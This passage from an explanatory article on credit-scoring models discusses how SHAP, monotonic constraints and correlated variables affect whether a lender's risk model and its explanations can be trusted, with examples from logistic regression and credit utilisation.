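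The two companies' main findings are compatible, because a lender needs both a model that behaves correctly and an accurate explanation of it. Constraints address the first need and Zest AI's test addresses the second. SHAP can correctly show that a model treats past-due debt as a good sign, which gives the lender an accurate explanation of a bad model.

### Readable but misleading

Correlated variables cause problems in readable models too. McBurnett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 30 variables of another NeuroDecision model. Two variables were not statistically significant, and the coefficient of a third had the wrong sign. A reader who took the formula literally would draw a false conclusion about borrowers.

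The model 2x₁ − x₂ from the permutation section has the same fault, although it is additive and very short. A monotonic constraint would rule it out but would allow both x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, which lead to different reasons for refusing the same firm. Constraints can correct a wrong sign but can't determine how two overlapping variables should share an effect, so developers have to drop one or combine them before training.

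A constraint can also hide a true pattern. Zhao and Cochran suggest that very low utilisation can be a sign of risk, because a borrower who hardly uses credit gives little evidence of how they would handle more debt. If a lender constrains the model so that predicted risk never falls as utilisation rises, the curve will be roughly flat at the low end, and a validator will see nothing unusual. Because the developers imposed the expected shape, it isn't evidence that the model has learned something true about borrowers. To check the assumption, the validator also has to fit an unconstrained model and see where the two curves differ.
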